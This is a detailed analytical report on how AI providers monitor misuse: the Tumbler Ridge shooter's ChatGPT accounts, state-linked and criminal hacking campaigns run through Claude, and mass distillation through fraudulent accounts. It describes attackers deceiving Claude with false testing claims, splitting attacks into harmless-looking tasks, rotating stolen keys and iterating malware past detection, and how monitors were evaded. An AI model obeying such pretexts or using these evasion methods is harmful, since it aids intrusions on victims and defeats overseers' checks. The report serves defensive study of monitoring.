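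The plaintiffs' and OpenAI's versions of events call for different remedies. If the plaintiffs are right, the reviewers judged the case correctly even under the old threshold, and loosening it wouldn't help much as long as someone with other priorities could overrule them. OpenAI would need to give the final decision to people trained in assessing threats, or at least record who overruled the reviewers and why. If OpenAI is right, its staff disagreed in good faith about a hard case, and a strict rule decided the outcome.

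Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are the people who profit from them, which he sees as a problem in either case.

### The second account

OpenAI already had a system for finding people who return after a ban, including bans over violence. O'Leary concedes that the system missed the second account but doesn't explain why.

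Account signals can link a new account to a banned one, but one person with a free account leaves far fewer of these links than a commercial network with hundreds of accounts. Some links are also ambiguous because a whole family or school can share a network address, so banning every account weakly linked to a banned one would punish many innocent people.

Weak evidence linking a new account to a banned one could still help OpenAI decide which conversations to review. OpenAI could lower the classifier's threshold for any new account that might belong to someone it had banned over violence. The lower threshold would probably catch a returning user who went back to violent scenarios, and it would not flag a sibling asking for homework help. Nobody has published a test of this approach.

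OpenAI found the shooter's second account once it had her name, so something in the account probably identified her. If her first account contained the same details, a search for them in June 2025 might have connected the two accounts as soon as she registered again. This is an inference, because OpenAI hasn't said how it made the match.

OpenAI may also have made it easier to return. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI's help page told people with deactivated accounts they could register again immediately with a different email address. That advice is reasonable for someone who lost an account over a minor violation, but it makes no sense for someone banned over gun violence. OpenAI could have fixed this by giving those users different instructions.

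The monitors might have caught the second account without linking it to the first. Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, covers a media report that the shooter discussed violence and weapons with ChatGPT in the months before the attack. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) adds that the conversations reportedly touched on avoiding another ban, which would have been a fairly strong sign of a returning user. These reports warrant some caution because the magazine article behind the September coverage doesn't describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026).

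If the reports are accurate, OpenAI had a second chance to flag the same person for the same kind of content. Either its classifiers missed the content, or they flagged it and nobody followed up. OpenAI would need a better classifier in the first case and faster or more thorough review in the second. O'Leary promised in the letter that OpenAI would periodically reassess its automated systems' thresholds, which would help only in the first case.

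Threat assessment specialists (people trained to judge whether someone is likely to turn violent) told Mother Jones that attackers often get around bans and continue planning. A ban without a referral to the police can therefore leave the company unable to see what the person is doing and the police unaware of them. A source in Canadian law enforcement thought the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk.

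OpenAI has since announced milder measures. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. A paused user has less reason to open a new account than a banned one, so the user's history is more likely to stay in one account, where a reviewer can read it. This is a guess about user behavior, and OpenAI has published no results.

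### What a referral might have changed

The RCMP already knew about the shooter. In 2023 police went to her home after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms. At one point they confiscated guns from the home, which were later returned. She had also been hospitalized involuntarily. If none of this led to an effective intervention, another warning might not have either.

However, a referral would have told the police about the violent scenarios, in addition to what they already knew about the fire, the guns and the hospital. An officer with both sets of facts would have had more reason to visit the family or ask for a psychiatric assessment. Keeping the confiscated guns would not have been enough, since authorities say the shooter used different ones.

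A referral in June 2025 would also have come eight months before the attack, and a single visit that summer might have had little effect by February. A warning based on the second account could have come much closer to the attack, so failing to find that account may have mattered more than the original decision not to refer her. This depends on when she used the second account and what she wrote there.

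British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said that from the outside it looked as if OpenAI could have prevented the deaths. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for not alerting the police. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) quotes Eby calling the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Neither Eby's comments nor Altman's apology is evidence about what the police would have done if alerted. Mother Jones, which has spoken to several threat assessment specialists, concludes that this is difficult to know.

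Police worried about someone can also approach OpenAI themselves, but they rarely make emergency requests. OpenAI received 10 emergency requests for user data from governments in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. An officer has to suspect that a ChatGPT account matters before asking about it, and in this case only OpenAI had reason to suspect that.

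Referrals in other cases have had mixed results. OpenAI passed information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police allege that the man's chats over a two-month period included plans to murder his son, aged eight, and to attack officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. The referral may have saved the boy's life, but the man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

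Anthropic referred a user to the police in August 2026 after he claimed to have bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that the threat came on a Friday afternoon and Anthropic told the police on Tuesday morning. The man said he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had not charged him. If he had been serious, he would have had the whole weekend to act. His threat may have been much easier to recognize than the Tumbler Ridge conversations, because he named a target and a weapon.

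### The arguments for and against a lower threshold

A company that sees only a person's chats can't easily judge whether an attack is imminent. Threat assessment teams collect information from families, schools, employers and the police, and many past shootings happened after each of these had noticed something but nobody had combined the information. With a lower threshold for reporting, the company would pass more cases to people who can combine it. Friends or strangers may notice a threat on social media and report it. Usually nobody outside the company sees a user's private chatbot conversations, so if the company doesn't report a threat made in one, there may be no warning from that source.

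Giansante (2026) argues in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that the law should set the threshold for reporting. Banks must report transactions linked to money laundering, and health professionals must report patients who pose a serious threat. As of May 2026, no Canadian law clearly required AI companies to do anything similar, so each company chose its own standard and faced no penalty for setting it too high. The plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits are asking the courts to create such a duty. They compare ChatGPT to a therapist, who must act on a patient's credible threat under a well-known California precedent.

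The main objections to a lower threshold concern the people it would wrongly catch. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that police don't always react appropriately to reports. Alex Taylor's death shows that calling the police about someone in a mental health crisis can end in their death, even when a parent makes the call. OpenAI also worries that unnecessary police visits distress families. People who expect to be reported may also stop telling ChatGPT about violent thoughts, which would give the chatbot and the monitors fewer chances to respond.

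Police capacity is not much of an objection at the current level, since 200 referrals in a quarter is about two a day, apparently spread over several countries. It could become an objection if the referral threshold fell a long way. For comparison, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports about child sexual exploitation to the US clearinghouse in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times its rate of law enforcement referrals in the third quarter. That system can handle the volume partly because a central body sorts the reports, and because an abusive image is illegal whoever uploads it. Violent scenarios are harder to judge because they may be plans, fantasies or fiction.

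Having experts screen flagged conversations seems better than simply sending more cases to the police. Giansante reports that after the shooting, Canada's AI minister discussed with Altman a protocol under which Canadian experts would assess these conversations and decide whether to notify law enforcement. The experts would need some information about the person beyond the chat, or they would face the same difficulty as OpenAI's reviewers. But they would have no commercial interest in the decision, and they could dismiss most false alarms before police visited anyone.

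Alerts can also go to parents. Since July 2026 OpenAI has notified parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. The shooter may have been 17 when OpenAI banned her, but the company didn't introduce parental controls until autumn of that year, and many families never link their accounts.

### Whether OpenAI flagged other attackers

Mother Jones identifies several other attackers who had used ChatGPT. In none of these cases has anyone publicly reported a flag before the violence.

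| Attack | Reported use of ChatGPT | Known flag before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas car bombing, January 2025 | Questions about explosives and surveillance | None reported |
| Florida State University shooting, April 2025 | Suicidal thoughts, questions about school shooters, advice on a gun | None reported; OpenAI identified the account afterward |
| School stabbing in Finland, May 2025 | Hundreds of queries over nearly four months | None reported |
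| Murder and suicide in Connecticut, August 2025 | Conversations that allegedly reinforced paranoid beliefs | None reported |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, February 2026 | Scenarios involving gun violence | First account flagged and banned, second account missed |

An account may have been flagged even if no flag has been made public. The public learned about the Tumbler Ridge flag only because The Wall Street Journal reported it, and OpenAI has not commented publicly on the Finnish case. The list also leaves out anyone who was stopped in time by a referral.

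In the Florida case, the accused gunman asked ChatGPT how to operate his shotgun three minutes before he began firing. Human review can't work that fast. A blocking monitor could have withheld the answer, but he already had the weapon and was about to use it. His earlier conversations offered a better opportunity to intervene. He had written about suicide, asked what happens to school shooters in court, and asked when the student union would be busiest. Each of these messages has an innocent explanation, but together they would have been good reason for a monitor that combined evidence across conversations to send the account to a reviewer. This is an inference from the published chat logs, made with hindsight.

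A monitor of this kind should have had even more time in the case of the Finnish attacker, who spent four months asking about subjects including stabbing tactics and mass killings.

Some potential attackers use accounts that the provider rarely examines. More than nine million people use ChatGPT through business plans, whose terms largely prevent OpenAI's staff from seeing their conversations. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor these accounts for safety, but an industry source told Mother Jones that they are often "a total blind spot". A threat assessment specialist who had worked on about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots said most of them involved possible violence in corporate workplaces.

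## Hacking campaigns run with AI models

Banning the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account did little good because she opened another. Professional hackers expect bans, so they spread their work over many accounts from the start or use API keys stolen from paying customers. This makes them harder to catch by checking one account or conversation at a time.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign by a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, describes how the group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the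 work by itself, while human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps.

The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. The story was believable because companies hire testers to break into their systems. The group's software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

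Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) in December how the company detected the attack. Anthropic was running several automated monitors, including cyber classifiers and YARA rules, the pattern-matching rules that security teams use to recognize malware. One of these monitors triggered an immediate human investigation, but Graham didn't say which. Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained.

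By then, up to two weeks had passed since the first offensive activity that Anthropic could confirm. Anthropic spent another ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them, so some accounts may have stayed active for more than three weeks.

The attacks themselves moved much faster. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to scan a target and gain a foothold, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. In another, Claude took two to six hours to steal and sort a database. A victim that went through both stages could have lost its data in three to ten hours. An alarm the next day might have protected many of the other victims, but only a blocking monitor could have prevented the first theft.

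### Signals that were available earlier

At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken two weeks. Graham answered that the group had hidden where its traffic came from, split the attack into harmless-looking pieces and deceived the model. Magaziner thought any request to find vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately. That rule would probably have caught the campaign, but it would also have flagged every security team using Claude to check its own systems for vulnerabilities.

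CyberScoop's *Policymakers grapple with fallout from Chinese AI-enabled hack* reports that Anthropic relied mostly on monitoring users' behaviour rather than on guardrails inside the model. The hackers behaved unusually in several ways, though some would have been more useful than others for detecting them.

At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several per second. No person could type that fast, so a program was sending them, but many ordinary customers also run Claude from programs. Claude also read far more than it wrote, because it was going through stolen data. A company that uses Claude to summarize documents would show the same imbalance.

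The timing of the operators' activity was even less useful for detecting the campaign. They kept to the Chinese working day, took lunch breaks and observed national holidays, which helped Anthropic work out who they were, but a huge number of innocent people keep the same hours.

The range of targets would have been a better clue, because a security firm may test several clients at once but is unlikely to have permission from banks, chemical companies and government agencies in several countries. A monitor could have listed the outside systems attacked from each account and requested proof of permission as the list grew. But the group used separate accounts for different targets, so each list would have stayed short until someone connected the accounts.

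The group's tools were mostly open-source programs that legitimate security testers also use. Claude's actions after the break-in were more distinctive. In the database example, it created a hidden account for later access, downloaded the data and sorted it by its intelligence value. A tester has to show that data can be stolen, but has little reason to go through it. A monitor that looked for this combination of actions would probably have raised few false alarms, but it could have detected the intrusion only after the break-in.

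Nobody has published a test of these signals on the campaign's transcripts. Anthropic says it has since improved its cyber classifiers and started to build early detection for autonomous attacks, but reports no results.

### An extortion campaign with the same excuse

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threatened to publish it unless they paid. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude analysed the stolen financial records to set the ransoms, which ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and wrote the ransom notes.

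The criminal kept instructions in a file that Claude Code used as context for every interaction. In it, he or she claimed that the work was authorized security testing under support contracts, but also included detailed attack methods and rules for choosing victims. A monitor would therefore have had both the claim and much of the evidence against it in the same file in every session.

The ransom notes were even clearer evidence of misuse, since a security tester has little reason to write personalized threats with payment deadlines. A classifier for such notes would have flagged them too late to protect the first victim, but if that had led to a quick ban, many of the others might have been spared. This is an inference, because Anthropic hasn't said what led it to the accounts or when Claude wrote the first note.

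Anthropic began developing a classifier for this kind of activity only after finding the campaign. The espionage group was using much the same excuse within weeks of the August report. If the new classifier caught the group, that would be a good argument for building monitors from past cases, but Anthropic hasn't said whether it did.

### Malware rebuilt until nothing detected it

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian espionage campaign by an actor that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The actor targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North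 Africa.

GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products recognized its malware. When a product did, the agents rewrote the malware and tried again until it went undetected. The human operator mostly adjusted the reusable instruction files that the agents followed.

The AI provider has a much better chance of noticing a malicious program than antivirus software on a victim's computer, because the provider can see every failed version and the reason for each rewrite. The antivirus software examines only the finished program, which the agents have already tested against such software. Some legitimate testers also practise getting past antivirus software, but they would rarely run phishing sites that imitate government bodies and export other people's mailboxes in bulk, as this group did. A monitor would need to see those activities together to distinguish the group from legitimate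 testers.

Anthropic hasn't said how it detected GTG-20006 or how long the group had been using Claude, so it's impossible to judge how well the monitors worked.

### Stolen keys

An API key is a secret string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request, so the provider knows whose account to charge. Anyone who has the key can use the account. Companies often accidentally leave keys in public code, mobile apps or websites.

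Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes an early case. A network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 collected exposed customer credentials and used them to enter accounts on AI services, including Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for accessing OpenAI's models. Its developers built tools to bypass the safeguards, and others resold the access with instructions. The buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Malpedia's *Storm-2139*, an entry in an online catalogue of threats, adds that the network routed traffic through a relay server and took keys from American companies.

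Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and a court allowed it to seize a website central to the scheme. Suspected members then emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One email claimed that a single relay had more than 3,500 users. Nobody has confirmed that number, but the emails gave Microsoft evidence that it could not have gotten by monitoring the models' traffic.

Microsoft hasn't said how it first noticed Storm-2139 or how long the stolen keys had been in use. A classifier that checked the finished images could have worked no matter whose key was used. Customers must not be able to switch it off, since a thief with a customer's key may be able to change any setting the customer can.

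By 2026 hackers were using stolen AI keys to run their attacks. Anthropic describes several criminals whom it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. They took AI keys from several of their victims and used one for roughly three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed another company and continued an attack on a nonprofit. Three weeks was enough time to do a lot of damage, since in another case they went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

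A French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause), whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign in the spring of 2026 entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, which were European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers, and published a search engine for looking up people connected to a political movement. The hacktivist's own software found exposed keys, checked that they worked and switched between them, so that the attacks blended in with the owners' traffic.

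According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen key, or use it to get computing that someone else pays for and to disguise their activity as the key owner's. Some thieves sell keys to resale networks instead of using them.

The cover is what defeats account signals. The payment details belong to a real company, the account may be years old, and nothing connects it to anyone the provider has banned. Volume may not help much either. Suppose a company sends 50,000 requests on an average day, with a standard deviation of 5,000, and a thief adds 3,000. The increase is

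3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6

standard deviations, which looks like an ordinary busy day. If the thief spreads the same work over ten such companies, each one's traffic rises by only 0.06 standard deviations. An alert based on volume would work much better for a company that normally sends 500 requests a day.

Responding to a stolen key is also harder, because a ban would shut down an innocent company's product. The provider has to cancel the key and have the customer replace it, which fails if the thief still has access to the customer's systems. Anthropic describes one piece of malware that kept sending its operators new login sessions from infected machines after the old ones stopped working.

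A classifier that reads the requests and the agent's actions still works, because it doesn't rely on who is paying. A monitor could also look for changes in how a key is used, such as when a retailer's key normally used to answer delivery questions is suddenly used to scan other companies' networks. The customer could notice an unexplained bill. Providers could also search public code for keys they issued and cancel them before anyone misused them. Anthropic hasn't said which of these methods, if any, ended the two campaigns.

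### What 832 banned accounts had in common

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, looking for behaviours that mark the most dangerous hackers. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample may not represent everyone Anthropic banned. They extracted 13,873 observations from summaries of the accounts' activity and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods.

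The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the threat posed by the user, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or potential harm. Because the score is a sum, someone who builds working malware can still score fairly high without a known victim, whereas multiplying the parts would have given a score of zero.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to this increase. The score also draws on Anthropic's own classifiers, so changes to them could have changed the scores even if users behaved the same way. However, the mix of activities changed too. Searching for user accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common, while phishing fell by 8.6%. This suggests at least part of the increase came from hackers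 using Claude at later stages of their attacks.

Most users wanted help with preparation, and 560 of the 832 used Claude to develop malware. The strongest marker of a high-risk account was lateral movement (getting from one machine to others inside a network). Only 54 accounts used Claude for this, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Extracting stored passwords and planting web shells (small programs that let an intruder control a server remotely) were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group.

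Some traditional warning signs were weak predictors of risk. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with risk, and the number of techniques 0.27, so each explains less than 8% of the variation in scores. Whether people used the chat interface, the API or Claude Code also made no significant difference.

The markers that did well have serious limits as alarms. They did well partly because of how the team built the score, which counts using Claude inside a live network as a larger contribution to harm. An alarm for lateral movement alone would have flagged only 6.5% of these accounts. The study also includes only banned accounts, so it doesn't measure how often legitimate testers do the same things. The markers therefore seem better suited to deciding which flagged accounts to investigate first.

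The espionage group from September 2025 got the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It was exceptional because it built software around Claude that let the model carry out one step after another and decide what to do next. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) argues that such software is a more durable sign of danger than any list of techniques, because less dangerous hackers are also starting to use AI in the later stages of an attack.

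Anthropic has expanded its classifiers, including those that read a model's internal activity, to cover techniques associated with high scores. It is still developing ways to detect attacks in which the model chooses the next step. Its most capable models now block some requests immediately, such as those for ransomware or mass data theft. Security professionals can join a verification program to continue riskier but legitimate work.

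Verification is a sensible response to people who falsely claim to be testers, because Anthropic no longer has to rely on their word. But a key stolen from a verified firm could be a problem if it carried the firm's permissions. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic said it had found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models. That is encouraging, but Anthropic hasn't published how much the new classifiers improved detection.

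### Comparing sessions from different accounts

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that groups similar sessions from different users. It is meant to detect attackers who divide their work, and they give the September 2025 espionage campaign as an example of this problem.

To create realistic attacks, the team had a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, supervise several copies of GPT-5.2 on difficult hacking exercises. The supervisor had access to the real goal but gave each copy a narrow task presented as ordinary engineering. It solved none of the exercises alone and about 37% with the other models' help. The success rate matters because an attack that stayed hidden but never succeeded would be a poor test of a monitor.

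The team then mixed the attack sessions with harmless records of agents writing code and browsing the web, using either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the mixing five times with different harmless conversations. The new monitor and the single-session monitor both used GPT-4.1 mini as a judge, so the comparison mostly shows the effect of the grouping.

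| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single-session | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across sessions | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single-session | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across sessions | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single-session, lower threshold | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across sessions, lower threshold | 85.0% | 4.30% |

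With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, a monitor that groups sessions catches about 11 percentage points more of the attacks than the single-session monitor at the same false positive rate. When both catch 85% of the attacks, the grouping monitor refuses fewer than half as many harmless conversations.

The team reports that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, but this is hard to confirm from these figures because the false positive rates differ between the two mixtures. Catching about 85% of attacks does require a higher false positive rate in the larger mixture, 4.3% compared with roughly 3% in the smaller one. A likely reason is that more harmless sessions resemble parts of an attack by coincidence, so they end up in the same groups and make the weak signs of misuse harder to pick out.

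The number of false alarms grows much faster than the rate. In the team's example of 272 harmful conversations, the larger mixture has 27,200 harmless ones, and the monitor would refuse about 1,170 of them. Even if it also refused every harmful conversation, its precision would be only

272 / (272 + 1,170) ≈ 19%

In the smaller mixture, the monitor would refuse about 84 harmless conversations, and its precision would be at most 76%. A real service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. If the ratio were 100,000 to one and the false positive rate stayed at 4.3%, the monitor would refuse 4,300 harmless conversations for each harmful one. At that ratio, using the monitor to choose cases for further review would make more sense than letting it refuse requests on its own.

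Six people who fully understood how the monitor worked spent two months trying to beat it. They found that rewording tasks could scatter an attack among several groups, so the team changed the monitor to compare each request with a set of related groups. The monitor also caught ordinary attempts to trick a model into helping, because people reused variations of the same trick under different user names. Its flag rate rose as related activity built up across sessions, but within a single conversation it rose early and then levelled off.

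This approach should help with stolen keys, since it compares the contents of sessions regardless of who pays for them. Switching between keys could even give a thief away, because unrelated companies would seem to be working on the same attack. However, the experiment didn't include stolen keys, and nobody has published a test of the monitor on a real campaign. A provider might also be unable to keep the sessions it needs to compare if the keys belonged to customers with zero data retention.

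An attacker can also divide the work among models from different companies, so no single provider has all the sessions. GTG-50029, for example, compared findings from several AI models. Anthropic has agreements to share technical signs of an attack with other leading AI companies, and it did so after the espionage campaign, but it had no signs to share until it had found the attackers.

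## Mass copying of Claude through fraudulent accounts

Distillation campaigns target Claude itself, whereas hackers use Claude to get at somebody else's data. Distillation means training a model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher), which gives the student much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes this practice from adversarial distillation, which often involves covert access to another company's model in breach of its terms of use.

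A single request in such a campaign looks like ordinary work, because the copiers mostly want Claude to write code, use tools and reason through problems, as many paying customers do. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its insights on real data. The prompt becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all seeking the same narrow skill. A classifier that reads one message at a time therefore has very little to detect.

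### The campaigns and the replies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them.

| Company | Disclosed | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
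|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 150,000 | Unknown |
| Moonshot | February | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Unknown |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 13 million | Unknown |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
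| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |

The averages treat May to July as three full months. Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic has measured, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The later totals are much higher than the earlier ones, partly, perhaps, because detection improved.

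Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, when the paper covered an earlier version of the accusation in June (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). But in July, China's Ministry of Commerce said that American accusations of distillation "lack any actual evidence" and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

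The ministry is right that outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic has published totals and descriptions, but not the account records behind them. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), make similar accusations against six companies in a joint advisory on distillation. This somewhat supports Anthropic's account, although the agencies may have relied partly on what the AI companies told them. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry called the advisory groundless the next day and described distillation as common practice.

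Lichtenberg (2026) describes a global debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. That debate has limited bearing on monitoring. Opening thousands of accounts under false identities would be fraud even if distillation were acceptable, and account signals can detect that fraud. The ministry's July statement doesn't mention the accounts.

### What gives the accounts away

Checking whether accounts share a payment method is a good first step. In February Anthropic found accounts that did so in DeepSeek's campaign. One card paying for hundreds of supposedly unrelated accounts is hard to explain innocently, though an employer might pay for many of its staff that way. Operators can evade this check with virtual cards, which can give every account its own card number, and Alibaba's first group of accounts used them.

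The network address is less reliable. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the copiers connect through proxies, computers that relay traffic so that it appears to come from somewhere else. Most of the accounts Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Residential proxies are particularly troublesome because they send traffic through ordinary people's home connections, so Anthropic could lock out a household by blocking its address. IC3 (2026), a public notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, explains that some of these people installed an app that promised to pay them for spare bandwidth, without realizing that criminals would use their connection.

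Disposable email addresses are weak evidence by themselves, since plenty of people use them to avoid spam. The combination is more telling. Suppose 2% of honest customers use a disposable address, 5% connect through a proxy and 3% pay with a virtual card. If these habits were independent, the share of honest customers with all three would be

0.02 × 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.00003

or 3 in 100,000. But they aren't independent, because someone who cares a lot about privacy may well do all three. The true share could be many times higher, and a ban based only on this combination would hit those people hardest.

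Volume can expose an account that does more than one person could. At Alibaba's peak, each account averaged at most about 860 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds, day and night. The US agencies recommend comparing an account's usage with the subscription it pays for, and watching for new accounts that go straight to maximum use. These checks seem sensible for subscriptions meant for one person, but they are less useful for the API, where a busy customer's software may send far more.

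Limits on each account's volume would also miss copying spread more thinly across accounts. Xiaomi's 400,000 requests went through more than 1,500 accounts over 20 days, an average of about 13 a day per account. Moonshot once relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day. Some accounts probably sent many more requests than average, but a limit would have to be impractically low to catch most of them.

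A monitor can compare the timing of traffic across accounts to find those whose activity rises and falls together, even if each one sends little traffic. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized traffic in identical patterns, which suggested to Anthropic that software was dividing one job among them. Office workers in one time zone also start and stop together, so the monitor would need a closer match than shared working hours.

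Repeated prompts are the best evidence of what the accounts are for, but they don't appear in every campaign. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the exchanges for training. Real people wrote those requests, so the wording would have varied as much as in ordinary traffic.

### From one account to an organisation

An investigation might begin with an account that a classifier flagged for repetitive prompts. Investigators can then look for other accounts with the same payment method, addresses or timing, and link them into a network. This probably identifies whoever opened the accounts, but not necessarily whoever is doing the copying.

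Copiers often buy access from proxy services, also called transfer stations, which resell Claude to people who can't get it directly. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. Because payment details lead only to the reseller, investigators have to examine the requests and their metadata to identify the copier.

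Anthropic says it attributed each campaign to a company with high confidence. Request metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it combined metadata with evidence about infrastructure and checked the timing against the company's public product plans. Other companies had sometimes seen the same actors on their own services. A match with a product plan would be weak evidence alone, since AI companies release models often, but it is a useful check on the other evidence.

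If Anthropic bans only the accounts carrying one company's requests, a reseller can move that company to other accounts. Banning the reseller's whole network cuts off all of its customers, including people who may not know that the service is fraudulent.

Some copying is harder to trace through accounts. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from data vendors who had collected them from other people's use of Claude. Account signals from those exchanges would have led to the people who sent the requests, not to the buyer. But SenseTime also used Claude directly to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, and that activity could have exposed it. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy service, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to collect users' exchanges for training. The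 traffic would have come from real users with real tasks, so monitoring would have had to identify the service itself.

### The ban that moved the traffic

Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. The first contained nearly 5,000 accounts, which used residential proxies, disposable addresses and virtual cards. Anthropic found and banned that pool, and Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to the second.

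This correctly detected thousands of accounts, a large success by that measure, but it did much less to limit what Alibaba could still do. The US agencies say that Chinese companies use automated failover, in which software switches to another route when a provider blocks the current one. The number of banned accounts is therefore a poor measure of progress against such an actor. A more informative measure would be how many exchanges the actor collected in the week after the ban compared with the week before, but Anthropic hasn't published this.

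An earlier disclosure gives a rough idea. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a letter dated 10 June, in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day. If the September total runs to the end of July and both counts are complete, Alibaba collected at least 122 million more in the following 56 days:

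(151 − 28.8) / 56 ≈ 2.2 million a day

Under those assumptions, the traffic more than tripled after Anthropic had identified the company behind it. Alternatively, the June count may have missed much of the May traffic, which Anthropic found later. Anthropic hasn't reconciled the two figures, and either explanation reflects poorly on the monitoring in place that spring.

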